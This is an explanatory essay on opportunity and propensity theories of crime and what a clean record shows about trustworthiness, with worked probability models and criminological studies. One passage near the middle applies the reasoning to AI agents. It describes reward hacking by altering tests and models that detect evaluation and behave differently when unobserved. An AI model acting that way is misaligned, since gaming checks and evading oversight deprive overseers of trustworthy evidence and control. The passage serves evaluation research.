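# Opportunity theories of crime and judging trustworthiness under limited opportunity

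## What a clean record can and cannot show

Opportunity theories of crime claim that misconduct depends largely on the situations people meet, and not only on fixed character. Employers and parole boards routinely trust people more because they have behaved well so far, and these theories complicate that judgement if they are right.

Suppose a bookkeeper has worked at a small firm for ten years without a known theft, and a partner has had to countersign every payment she prepared. The partner retires, and the owner, impressed by her record, gives her sole signing power over the firm's account. The record gives the owner some reason for confidence, but how much depends on why it is clean.

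A clean record is a history with no known misconduct, which is not the same as a history with no misconduct. An opportunity is a situation in which someone could commit a given kind of misconduct, with some gain, effort and risk attached. The bookkeeper is also an insider, someone with authorised access who can use it to harm the organisation that granted it. (The US government's cybersecurity agency draws the line wider: CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* page counts anyone who has or once had authorised access or inside knowledge, and includes harm done by accident.)

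### Four explanations of the same record

She may not want to steal. Her propensity, meaning her lasting tendency to take opportunities for misconduct, may be close to zero, as the owner presumably believes.

But she may never have had an opportunity. The countersigning partner was a guardian, which in criminology means anyone or anything whose presence makes misconduct harder or more likely to be discovered. If the partner was diligent, there may have been no payment she could divert. A clean payments ledger also would not rule out padded expense claims, because blocked misconduct sometimes moves to another place, time, target or method, which criminologists call displacement.

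She may also have had opportunities to steal but found none worth the risk. For example, she might not risk her salary and a possible prosecution for a few hundred dollars of petty cash. Or she may have been stealing for years without anyone noticing.

Her personnel file looks the same in every case, but the effect of giving her signing power differs. If she has no wish to steal, little changes. If only the partner was stopping her, the owner has just removed that obstacle. If the sums were too small to be worth stealing, they no longer are. If she is already stealing, she can now steal more.

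People with clean records commit most workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that 88% of perpetrators had no known earlier charge or conviction for fraud, and 85% had no known workplace discipline for it. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish thieves from other employees. About a fifth of perpetrators had been with their employer for more than ten years, and their frauds had the highest median loss of any tenure group, $200,000. These figures don't show that long-serving staff are more dangerous than new ones, because the survey covers only frauds that came to light and has no comparison group of honest employees, and the larger losses may only reflect wider access.

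### Diagnostic situations

The philosopher John Doris argues in *Lack of Character* (2002) that behaviour is "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance", so observers should be slow to infer a trait from consistent conduct. According to the book's second chapter, *Character and Consistency*, if someone is talkative at a string of parties where nearly everyone is talkative, that is poor evidence of an outgoing nature, because the parties explain the behaviour well enough. Evidence of a trait has to include some situations that work against the behaviour, so that the person's disposition becomes the better explanation. Doris calls such situations diagnostic. For misconduct, a diagnostic situation is one tempting enough that people of different propensities behave differently in it.

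Ten years of countersigned payments contain few situations of that kind, perhaps none. She did behave well, but almost anybody, including most dishonest people, would have left the money alone under the same arrangement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* explains that Doris and Gilbert Harman, another philosopher sceptical of character, both accept that people have stable "local" traits tied to narrow situations. They dispute that most people have broad traits, such as honesty in general, that show up reliably when the situation changes. On that account, the owner may well be right that the bookkeeper is reliable at preparing cheques for someone else to sign, and still know little about how she would act as the sole signatory.

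*Errors about errors* (2002), a reply in the journal *Mind*, accepts the experimental data but disputes Doris's scepticism about traits, arguing mainly that the experimental situations were inadequate tests of anybody's character. This objection does not undermine the demand for diagnostic situations, and if anything depends on it.

### What ten clean years are worth

Suppose that an untrustworthy bookkeeper offends at each opportunity with probability *a*. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of misconduct that somebody discovers and records. At each opportunity, she adds a mark to her record with probability *ad*, so the chance that her record stays clean over *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *ad*)^*n*.

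Suppose also that a trustworthy bookkeeper never offends, so that her record is certain to be clean. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is trustworthy than if not. For a clean record it comes to:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *ad*)^*n*

To use the likelihood ratio, the owner needs a base rate, which is the share of bookkeepers in general who are trustworthy. Suppose it is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that this bookkeeper is trustworthy, given her record. Suppose also that she had 250 opportunities, about two a month for ten years. These numbers are illustrative.

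| Conditions over the ten years | *a* | *d* | Chance that an untrustworthy bookkeeper's record stays clean | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some temptation, weak checks | 0.02 | 0.1 | 61% | 1.65 | 93.7% |
| Tight constraints, weak checks | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 90.0% |
| Some temptation, strong checks | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 56 | 99.8% |

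With some temptation and weak checks, the ten years raise the owner's confidence only from 90% to 93.7%. An untrustworthy bookkeeper would have stolen about five times on average in that period and would still have a clean record more often than not. To reach 99% under the same conditions, the owner would need about 1,200 clean opportunities, which would take 48 years.

Under tight constraints, a clean record is almost no evidence that the bookkeeper is trustworthy, because it reflects the constraints rather than the bookkeeper's character. The owner's estimate stays at the base rate of 90.0%. The record is strong evidence only when the bookkeeper faced both real temptation and strong checks.

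That last result changes when people know about the checks, because they respond to them. If the strong checks are obvious to everyone and cut an untrustworthy bookkeeper's rate of offending from 0.02 to 0.0002, the likelihood ratio falls from 56 to about 1.04, and the probability that a bookkeeper with a clean record is trustworthy falls back to 90.4%. Visible supervision is therefore a poor way to find out who would steal without it, though it may be an excellent way to prevent theft.

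The two simplifying assumptions also mostly make a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. If trustworthy people sometimes slip too, the likelihood ratio shrinks. It shrinks more if detection is not independent from one occasion to the next. If one untrustworthy bookkeeper in ten uses a method the auditors always catch, and the other nine use a method the auditors never catch, the average detection rate is still 0.1. But the likelihood ratio can never rise above about 1.11, because nine in ten untrustworthy bookkeepers will keep a clean record indefinitely.

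The ACFE's figures allow a rough check against real cases. If 88% of perpetrators had no earlier charge or conviction, a clean record multiplies the odds that an employee is honest by at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. That maximum assumes that no honest employee has ever been charged. If the owner was 90% confident that an employee was honest, a clean record would raise that confidence to at most about 91%.

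### The prize that was never on offer

So far the untrustworthy bookkeeper has stolen at a steady rate. A harder case is a bookkeeper who steals only when the amount passes some threshold. Suppose she would never risk her job for less than $100,000, and that under the old arrangement she could never have got away with more than $5,000. At every opportunity she had, *a* was exactly zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − 0)^*n*, which is 1 whatever *n* is. Her clean record is therefore no evidence that she is trustworthy, however long it is. Better auditing does not help, because there were no thefts to find.

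When untrustworthy people differ in what tempts them, a clean record can justify only so much confidence. If half of the untrustworthy tenth are petty thieves and the other half are waiting for a large enough prize, a long record under good checks will eventually weed out the petty thieves but not the others. The owner's confidence can therefore climb towards 94.7% (90 out of the remaining 95) but no further. The untrustworthy people who remain are also the ones to whom sole signing power matters most.

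The timing of an opportunity can limit what a clean record shows, just as its size can. In repeated dealings, cooperation often breaks down as the last round approaches, a pattern called end-game defection. A bookkeeper who intends to stay honest only until the month before she retires will have a clean record until then.

### The rule of three

A standard statistical rule for records with no failures is that if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, an upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. An event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never happening in *n* trials, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients.

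For the bookkeeper, 250 opportunities without a recorded theft put an upper bound on the rate of recorded theft of 3/250, or 1.2% per opportunity. If the firm detects only a tenth of thefts, the bound on actual theft is ten times higher, at 12%, or about 30 thefts in ten years.

The rule also ignores what the observer already knew, which matters a great deal when there are no failures to count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they started instead from a prior belief centred on the old agent's risk, the same 167 patients gave an upper limit of 0.11%. Likewise, an owner who draws a strong conclusion from a bookkeeper's clean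 record may be relying mostly on a prior opinion of bookkeepers in general.

More important for the signing power, the bound applies only to trials like those observed. A partner countersigned all 250 payments, so the bound does not apply to payments that no partner countersigns.

Engineers face the same problem when a machine will be used in different conditions from those it was tested in. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered how much a self-driving car's failure-free winter driving shows about its safety in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were equivalent to only about 120 failure-free summer ones. Even that required the assessor to be 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter, a belief the example supported with a lower share of hazardous scenarios in summer. The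 bookkeeper's employer cannot make that argument, because removing the second signature makes the new conditions more tempting than the old. The bookkeeper's clean record should therefore be discounted more heavily.

Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools, files or accounts, face a similar decision before release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound, updated as testing proceeds, on the chance that an agent's next task will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. A developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. In its basic form, the guarantee holds only if the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks after release. The method extends to known differences between the two, but this helps little with situations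 nobody thought to include.

Agents can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Reward hacking means reaching a measured goal by a route the designers did not intend, such as altering the test. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes it as optimising a proxy while failing the intended task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents a real opportunity to do this by providing files, a command line and a scoring program whose weak points they may come across during ordinary work.

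Evaluation awareness is a separate difficulty. The term refers to a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by the news agency AAP, some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no test is like the bookkeeper with a high threshold, in that its clean test record has a likelihood ratio of 1.

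### Four views of the bookkeeper

Researchers who study misconduct would advise the owner differently depending on which of four views they hold. On the opportunity view, sole signing power raises the risk of theft whoever holds it, so the owner should require a second signature again. On the propensity view, her conduct depends mainly on the lasting disposition she brought to the job, which the new power will reveal more than change. On the interaction view, the same power tempts some people strongly and others hardly at all, so the risk depends on both her character and her access. On the strategic view, she has behaved well because the job was worth more to her than anything she could take, and she will continue to do so only while that remains true.

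## The opportunity view: misconduct follows the chance to commit it

Criminologists who hold the opportunity view think their field spent too long on why some people become offenders and neglected why a particular offence happens where and when it does. Ronald Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, argues that criminal dispositions alone cannot explain when and where an offence happens, because it also requires a chance to commit it. He came to this position as a British government researcher, partly through work on training schools and hostels for young offenders. Whether residents absconded or reoffended seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on their personality or background.

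### Routine activity theory

The best-known statement of the view is routine activity theory, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. It explains predatory crime, in which an offender directly attacks a person or takes or damages property. Such a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present.

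In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) break a target's suitability down into its value, weight, visibility and how easily an offender can get at it. The guardian is usually a neighbour or co-worker rather than a police officer, and often protects the target unintentionally, just by being there. Nick Tilley's textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* points out that deterrence depends on whether the offender believes a guardian is present. Dummy cameras, for example, have deterred people in some places, at least for a while.

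Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of offenders. Suppose a town has 100 likely burglars, and each passes ten houses on a working day. If two in ten houses are empty, the burglars pass 200 empty houses a day in total. If more residents take jobs and four in ten houses are empty, the burglars pass 400. Burglary then doubles if they break into the same fraction of the empty houses they pass, even though the town has the same 100 burglars and their characters haven't changed.

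Cohen and Felson thought something similar had happened in the United States. They compared crime rates from 1947 to 1974 with an index of how far daily life had moved away from the home. The index was the number of married women in paid work plus the number of households without a married couple, divided by the total number of households. It rose along with the rates of burglary, robbery, assault, rape and homicide. They traced much of the growth in residential burglary during the 1960s to emptier homes and televisions that were easier to carry. Felson and Clarke say the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television on sale each year.

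These correlations are suggestive but weak evidence of causation. Much in American life changed steadily over those decades, and almost any two series that rise for 25 years will be correlated.

Criminologists later added two more roles. A handler is someone whose good opinion the likely offender wants to keep, such as a parent. A place manager looks after the location, as a shopkeeper or building superintendent does. Handlers restrain offenders, place managers protect places and guardians protect targets, and one person can fill several of these roles. If the bookkeeper admired the partner who countersigned her payments and would have hated to disappoint him, he was her handler as well as a guardian, and his retirement removed both restraints. But handlers can also encourage crime, and Tilley notes that friends sometimes egg an offender on.

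### Five ways to reduce opportunity

Clarke set out his practical programme, situational crime prevention, in 1980. It means changing the immediate setting of one specific kind of offence, as permanently as possible, so that the offence becomes harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish based it on a modest version of rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, but often hastily and with poor information. The measures rarely make an offence impossible, but they deter people for whom it was only just worth committing.

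Cornish and Clarke's 2003 list contains 25 techniques in five families. The workplace examples below illustrate each family.

| Family | Workplace example |
|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Require a second signature on every payment |
| Raise the risk | Count valuable stock every day |
| Cut the rewards | Pay a fixed travel allowance, so that inflating a receipt gains nothing |
| Cut provocations | Settle complaints about pay quickly and fairly |
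| Remove excuses | Have staff sign a clear rule on private use of the company card |

An electronics retailer in New Jersey tried the daily count in its warehouse. According to Felson and Clarke, thefts of the counted goods plummeted, and so did thefts of uncounted goods. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. Potential thieves probably knew about the new checks but overestimated how far they reached. The effect can fade as people learn how limited the checks are. When British police first used the breathalyser, drunken driving fell by more than the real risk of being stopped warranted, then began to rise again as drivers discovered how small that risk was.

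An employer who wants to know how much checks contributed to an employee's ten honest years has to consider what the employee believed about the checks, as well as what they were. A warehouse worker who wrongly thought that someone counted everything was tightly constrained, although an auditor would find no such count in the firm's procedures.

### Whether opportunity causes crime or only steers it

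Few criminologists have denied that crime requires opportunity, but they disagree about whether opportunity affects how much crime there is or only where and when it happens. Edwin Sutherland, a founder of American criminology, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation contributed to crime. He later changed his mind in a paper he left unpublished, where he included embezzlement among the crimes that depend partly on opportunity.

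Clarke himself was slow to claim that opportunity causes crime. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, recalls that the 1976 Home Office report *Crime as Opportunity* avoided the claim out of "conceptual confusion and timidity". He and Felson made it in 1998, with two main arguments.

The first argument is that opportunity is a necessary condition of crime. Nobody can commit an offence without the physical means to do it, whereas every sort of background includes both people who offend and people who don't. Felson and Clarke conclude that opportunity has at least as good a claim as upbringing or poverty to be a "root cause". But the argument doesn't establish this, because someone who thinks that opportunity only steers crime can agree that every theft needs a target and still hold that a determined thief will always find one. A critic's essay, *On why Opportunity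 Cannot be a Cause of Crime* (2017), also objects that opportunity in this sense is part of what a theory of crime ought to explain.

The better argument rests on the two positions' different predictions. If opportunity only affects where and when offenders act, blocking it will move their crimes elsewhere without changing the total, but if it is a cause of crime, the total will fall. The most useful evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an opportunity changes for reasons outside the researchers' control and unrelated to anyone's wish to take it.

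### Gas, helmets and immobilisers

The most famous of these experiments concerns suicide. In the 1950s British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. To save money, the industry switched to gas made from oil in the 1960s and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Clarke and Pat Mayhew, a Home Office colleague, tracked suicides in England and Wales. The last column here is the total minus gas suicides.

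| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Clarke gives the overall fall between 1958 and 1977 as 35%. The yearly totals fell 26% over that period; 35% is the fall from the 1963 peak to the 1975 low.

Clarke also says that few people turned to other methods, but how well the counts support this depends on the starting year. Between 1958 and 1977, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half as much as gas suicides fell. More than half of that rise came before 1963, by which time gas suicides had dropped by only a tenth. From 1963 to 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324. The later period fits Clarke's claim much better, though the counts are not adjusted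 for population growth.

Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if removing one convenient method prevents an act as deeply motivated as suicide, then removing opportunities should do at least as much against crimes with shallower motives. This is plausible but not certain. Gas was painless, bloodless and already in the house, and no other method had all three advantages, but a thief who wants money may have many ways of getting it that are nearly as good.

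In 1980 West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was now conspicuous, because they were unlikely to have a helmet with them. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell 65%, from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986.

The figures for the first few years also gave some support to the idea that thieves were switching vehicles. In 1983 motorcycle thefts were about 35,000 below their 1980 level, while car thefts were 18,000 above theirs and bicycle thefts 57,000 above. Bicycle thefts rose by more than motorcycle thefts fell, so switching cannot explain the whole rise. By 1986 bicycle thefts had dropped well below their 1980 level, and car thefts were only about 6,000 above theirs. Motorcycle thefts had fallen by 99,000, so at most a small part of that fall could have been offset by thefts of other vehicles. Felson and Clarke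 attribute the gradual pace of the decline to stricter enforcement and spreading knowledge of the rule, but a gradual decline is easier to explain by other causes than a sudden drop would be.

The European Union provided a cleaner test when it required every new car from 1998 to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. The rule applied only to new cars, so researchers could compare cars by year of manufacture. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimate that the device cut car theft by 40%, after counting the thefts that moved to cars without one. (An earlier version of the paper, using Dutch data from 1995 to 2008, estimated a 50% reduction.) Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700. The estimate accounts for the most obvious form of displacement, on which the suicide and motorcycle figures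 give only indirect evidence, but it does not cover thieves who switched to other crimes.

### Displacement

Displacement can happen when a security measure protects only some targets, as in an early British case. From 1971 all new cars in England had steering locks, but older cars did not. In London, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while thefts of older ones rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed, from 917 to 918. West Germany required locks on both old and new cars, and car theft there fell at once and stayed down.

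The London total may understate what the locks achieved, because car theft was rising generally at the time. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later Home Office report on vehicle security, concludes that steering locks slowed the rise but did not stop it. Even so, the contrast with Germany suggests that thieves switch when an equally easy target is next to the protected one. Felson and Clarke would expect this, because they argue that offenders switch when the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

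In most published evaluations, offenders seem to have found the alternatives too difficult or risky. A 1994 review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice covered 55 studies. It found no displacement in 22 and displacement that cancelled out only part of the gain in the other 33. Clarke summarises a larger 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, which covered 102 evaluations of situational prevention. That review found no displacement in 68, complete displacement in none, and a diffusion of benefits in 39.

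One of the evaluations concerned the cloning of customers' mobile phones, a fraud that cost as much as $800 million a year at its peak in 1996. American phone companies changed their systems to prevent it. Cloning almost disappeared, and there was no sign that the fraudsters had switched to the next most common method, using false identification to get phone service.

Apparent displacement can also be the work of different offenders. After London Underground modified its ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, fake £1 coins soon appeared. Officials assumed that the same people had switched to £1 coins. But a schoolboy could make a fake 50p by wrapping a 10p coin in foil, whereas a fake £1 took metalworking skill and equipment. The £1 fakes also turned up at different stations and never exceeded 3,500 a month, while the 50p fakes had peaked at nearly 95,000 a month.

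These findings are seriously limited because researchers can find displacement only where they look for it, usually in nearby places and similar offences. Tilley says that displacement spread over a wide area, or into quite different kinds of crime, is more or less impossible to detect. The reviews are therefore good evidence against the old assumption that all blocked crime moves elsewhere, but weaker evidence that little of it does.

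An insider may also find it easier to switch targets than a car thief does. The bookkeeper who can no longer divert payments may still handle supplier invoices and the payroll, and the same knowledge would help her abuse either. An owner who protects only the payments could leave these other targets exposed, as older cars were in London in 1973 when only the new ones had locks.

### Can a situation create the motive?

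The psychologist Richard Wortley argued in papers of 1997 and 2001 that situations can also precipitate crime, by prompting, pressuring or provoking people who had no thought of it beforehand. The account so far leaves this out, covering only how situations make it easier or harder to act on a motive the offender already has. In Tilley's example, people who came out for a drink get into a fight during a disorderly scramble for taxis late at night. A properly run queue would have prevented it. A workplace can do the same, for instance by humiliating an employee or setting a sales target that nobody can reach honestly.

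Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted much of the practical point, so they added a group of measures against provocation to their revised list. But they kept the underlying theory. In their view, a provoked person still chooses, but the provocation has made lashing out more satisfying. They also argued that precipitators matter most for people who would not otherwise offend, because a committed predator already has a motive and doesn't need to be provoked.

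Other criminologists, including Tilley, are open to treating anger and conscience as separate causes that work alongside an offender's judgment of whether a crime is worthwhile. If provocation only adds to the reward of stealing, a firm can offset it by making detection more likely. But if anger is a separate cause, an employee who feels cheated may steal despite an audit that would normally deter her.

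According to Wortley's argument, an employer judging a clean record also needs to know what pressures the employee faced. Suppose the bookkeeper had an easy ten years, with fair pay and a partner who treated her well. Even if she had real chances to steal throughout, an employer could infer little from her record about how she would behave under an owner who withheld her bonus.

### Judging the setting before the person

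On the opportunity view, the owner should look first at the job and ask what the bookkeeper could have taken under the old arrangement, who would have noticed, and what she thought would happen if they did. The owner should then ask the same questions about the new arrangement. The more the answers differ, the less the owner can rely on her past record. The natural experiments suggest that a number like *a*, the chance that an untrustworthy bookkeeper steals at a given opportunity, can change a great deal with the setting, even when the people stay the same.

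Clarke goes further and holds that easy and regular opportunities can draw generally law-abiding people into specific offences, "especially in their occupations". If so, the earlier model understated the owner's problem, because it assumed that a trustworthy bookkeeper stays trustworthy whatever job she holds. Ten years of real honesty would be accurate evidence of her character up to then, but sole signing power might still change her. Clarke admits that the evidence for this and his other bolder claims needs strengthening. The studies of gas, helmets and immobilisers do not settle the question, because they count acts across whole populations and cannot show whether the people who stopped, or never started, were otherwise law-abiding.

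The practical advice does not depend on that claim. The owner can bring back the second signature and have the bank send statements to someone other than the bookkeeper. Both are easier than finding out what she is really like, and would also protect the firm from her successor.

The opportunity view does not imply that everyone would steal given the chance. Clarke says that everyone has some probability of committing a crime, depending on their circumstances, and he rejects a hard line between criminals and other people. But he also allows for moral costs, which differ between offences. He suggests that many people might take small items from an employer, while few would mug an old lady in the street.

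Cohen and Felson took the supply of likely offenders as given. An owner can learn from their theory that sole signing power is dangerous, but not which of two applicants to appoint as bookkeeper. Self-control theorists and others who study lasting differences between people address the question of whom to appoint.

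## The propensity and interaction views: people differ in how they use the same chance

In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), the American criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argue that likely offenders are people with low self-control, who take what is attractive now and give little thought to the consequences. In their account, self-control depends mainly on how parents raise a child during the first ten years or so, and how children rank against one another in self-control is largely settled by the age of eight to ten. Most people gain self-control as they grow up, but a boy who is more impulsive than his classmates at ten should still be the more impulsive one when they are all forty.

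Low self-control should show up in minor imprudence as well as in crime. Heavy drinking, careless driving and faking illness to get a day off all bring immediate pleasure but trouble later, much as theft does.

If that is right, the bookkeeper's ten years provide evidence beyond her countersigned payments. The partner checked the payments, but nobody checked whether she was really ill when she called in sick, or whether she had started the work she said was nearly finished. Someone with low self-control would probably have given in to many such temptations over ten years, and the owner of a small firm would probably have noticed. This is the best argument from the propensity view against the claim that constraints make a clean record worthless.

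### How well self-control predicts misconduct

The reply works only if self-control predicts misconduct fairly well. Pratt and Cullen (2000), in *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime*, pooled 21 studies of nearly 50,000 people and found a correlation of more than 0.20 between low self-control and crime or similar behaviour. That made low self-control one of the strongest correlates of crime then known. The correlation was weaker in studies that followed people over time, and variables from social learning theory, which explains crime by what people learn from others, still helped predict crime.

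Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, pooled 99 studies from the following decade and found a higher correlation between self-control and deviance. It was 0.415 in studies that measured both at the same time and 0.345 in studies that measured deviance later. But they corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which typically raises correlations by 30 to 40%, so the raw correlations would be nearer 0.3 and 0.25. The raw correlations are more relevant to an owner watching a bookkeeper's habits, because those observations are also an unreliable measure of self-control.

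Even the corrected figure leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that self-control and later deviance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.345. Someone in the more self-controlled half of the population then has about a 61% chance of being in the better-behaved half, compared with 50% with no information about them. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.005 for the clean record over ten tightly constrained years, but it still isn't enough to decide whether to trust someone with the firm's account.

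The evidence on whether self-control is stable is mixed. Vazsonyi and colleagues cite one study that followed more than 1,000 children from preschool to fifth grade and found that they kept roughly the same rank order. Another study measured self-control five times between the ages of 10 and 25 and found that it was not stable. The criminologist Ronald Akers also argued in 1991 that the theory is circular, because researchers may use misbehaviour to measure the trait that is supposed to explain misbehaviour. This circularity matters less to the owner, who wants to predict theft and doesn't need to explain it.

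In the 2017 analysis, academic and organisational dishonesty had one of the weakest links with self-control of any kind of deviance, which is awkward for the owner. The result is not very surprising, because a bookkeeper who leaves petty cash alone for ten years while waiting for a $100,000 opportunity has a great deal of self-control.

Defenders of the propensity view can also point out that a small minority of people commit most crimes. Wikström, Ceccato and colleagues (2009), in *Activity Fields and the Dynamics of Crime*, studied a random sample of same-aged children in Peterborough, England. The most crime-prone group accounted for about 16% of the waking hours in the data and, going by the published rates, more than half of the crimes. But this concentration alone doesn't show that character is responsible, because the same few people might have had most of the opportunities.

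### Honesty-Humility

Honesty-Humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, is closer to what the owner cares about, which is whether an employee can be left alone with the money. Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020), in *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, quote a definition of the trait that includes "cooperating with others even when one might exploit them without suffering retaliation".

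To test whether the trait predicts behaviour, researchers give people a chance to cheat undetected. A participant tosses a coin in private and receives, say, €5 for reporting heads. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many people are prepared to lie from the share who report a win. If *p* is the chance of an honest win and *d* is the share of people prepared to lie, then the share who report a win is *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*. If 60% of participants report heads, for example, *d* is 20%.

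Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of this kind with 5,002 responses. They estimated that about a quarter of people were prepared to lie. The odds of lying roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility (an odds ratio of 0.53). Among people one standard deviation below the average, an estimated 38.1% would lie, compared with 14.8% of those one standard deviation above it. According to *Cheating to benefit others* (2023), the link also holds across reward sizes and levels of anonymity.

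This evidence is also partly circular, because one item on the questionnaire asks whether the person would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught. But Heck and colleagues found that the questions on modesty, which do not mention cheating, predicted lying about as well as the questions on fairness. The link was also no weaker when people filled in the questionnaire at least two weeks before the task.

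None of the other five HEXACO traits clearly improved the prediction once Honesty-Humility was included. One of them is conscientiousness, which covers being organised, careful and diligent. So the bookkeeper's punctuality and tidy ledgers, which looked like useful evidence under self-control theory, may be weak evidence of whether she would lie for money. Her Honesty-Humility score would be more useful, but the owner probably can't get a reliable one. Unlike the volunteers in these studies, someone who wants sole signing power has something to gain by looking honest on the questionnaire.

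A high score does not guarantee truthfulness either. Ścigała and colleagues told each participant that a stranger had been given £10 and had passed on either £1 or all of it. The researchers tripled that sum, and the participant then rolled a die in private to decide how to split it. The higher the number they reported, the more they kept. Participants whose partner had passed on only £1 reported an average of 3.95, whereas honest reporting would average 3.5. Those whose partner had passed on everything reported an average of 3.51, although they had ten times as much money to divide. Some people with very high Honesty-Humility seem to have reported a lower number than they rolled to avoid leaving a trusting partner with nothing. A bookkeeper with the same disposition might never steal from the firm but might still falsify an entry to protect a colleague who had trusted her.

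### Whether misconduct comes to mind at all

In that experiment, both the person and the treatment they had received affected what they reported. Per-Olof Wikström, a criminologist at Cambridge, has built a theory around this kind of combination. In the Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory*, the process begins with a temptation or a provocation. The person's moral rules and the norms of the setting then filter which responses come to mind. If a crime is not among them, the process ends there, without the person having to resist the crime or weigh it up.

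Self-control and deterrence affect only people who see the crime as an option and deliberate about it. Self-control matters when the person thinks the act is wrong but the people around them encourage it, and deterrence matters when the person sees nothing wrong with the act but the setting forbids it.

Gottfredson and Hirschi would look for self-control in any honest bookkeeper. In Wikström's theory, self-control matters when a bookkeeper thinks stealing is wrong but works among people who pad their expenses. It plays no part if taking the firm's money has never occurred to her, or if she sees nothing wrong with taking it and is stopped only by the need for a second signature.

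The theory also gives the owner a reason to be wary of routine. People act mostly out of habit in familiar circumstances and deliberate more in unfamiliar ones. After ten years of preparing payments the same way, the bookkeeper may be honest partly out of habit, and sole signing power would give her a reason to deliberate. This is speculative because criminologists know little about how much habit matters in crime, as Wikström (2025) concedes in *Explaining Criminal Careers As Crime Events*.

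### The Peterborough study

To test the theory, Wikström's team needed to know what kind of person was in what kind of setting when each crime happened. They recruited 716 children in and around Peterborough and interviewed them every year from age 13 to 17. In each interview, the teenagers went through four recent days hour by hour, saying where they were, who they were with, what they were doing and whether they had broken the law. The researchers measured propensity with questions about self-control and about how wrong it would be to do 16 things, from cycling through a red light to robbing someone with a weapon.

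Wikström and colleagues then calculated the number of crimes per 1,000 waking hours:

| Propensity | Other settings | With peers and no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| High | 0.9 | 8.4 |

Only one teenager in the low-propensity group reported any crime. In the high-propensity group, the rate was about nine times higher when they were out with peers and unsupervised. They also spent about twice as much of their time that way as the low-propensity group did, so they had more opportunities. But the table compares the groups in the same kind of setting, and the gap is still very large.

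*Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure* (Wikström, Mann and Hardie, 2018) reanalysed the data with a neural network. Propensity contributed most to predicting which hours contained a crime, though the setting also contributed substantially. The results also suggested that a risky setting multiplies everyone's chance of offending by roughly the same factor. If so, risky settings also raised the risk for low-propensity teenagers, but their risk started so close to zero that the increase wasn't visible.

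The same model predicted that reducing everyone's propensity by one standard deviation would cut crime by 63%, while reducing their exposure to risky settings by one standard deviation would cut it by 14.5%. This comparison unfairly favours the propensity view, because the study used a detailed questionnaire about each person but a rather crude description of each setting, covering the company, the activity and the neighbourhood. It did not record whether there was an unlocked bicycle nearby, the kind of immediate opportunity that Clarke emphasised.

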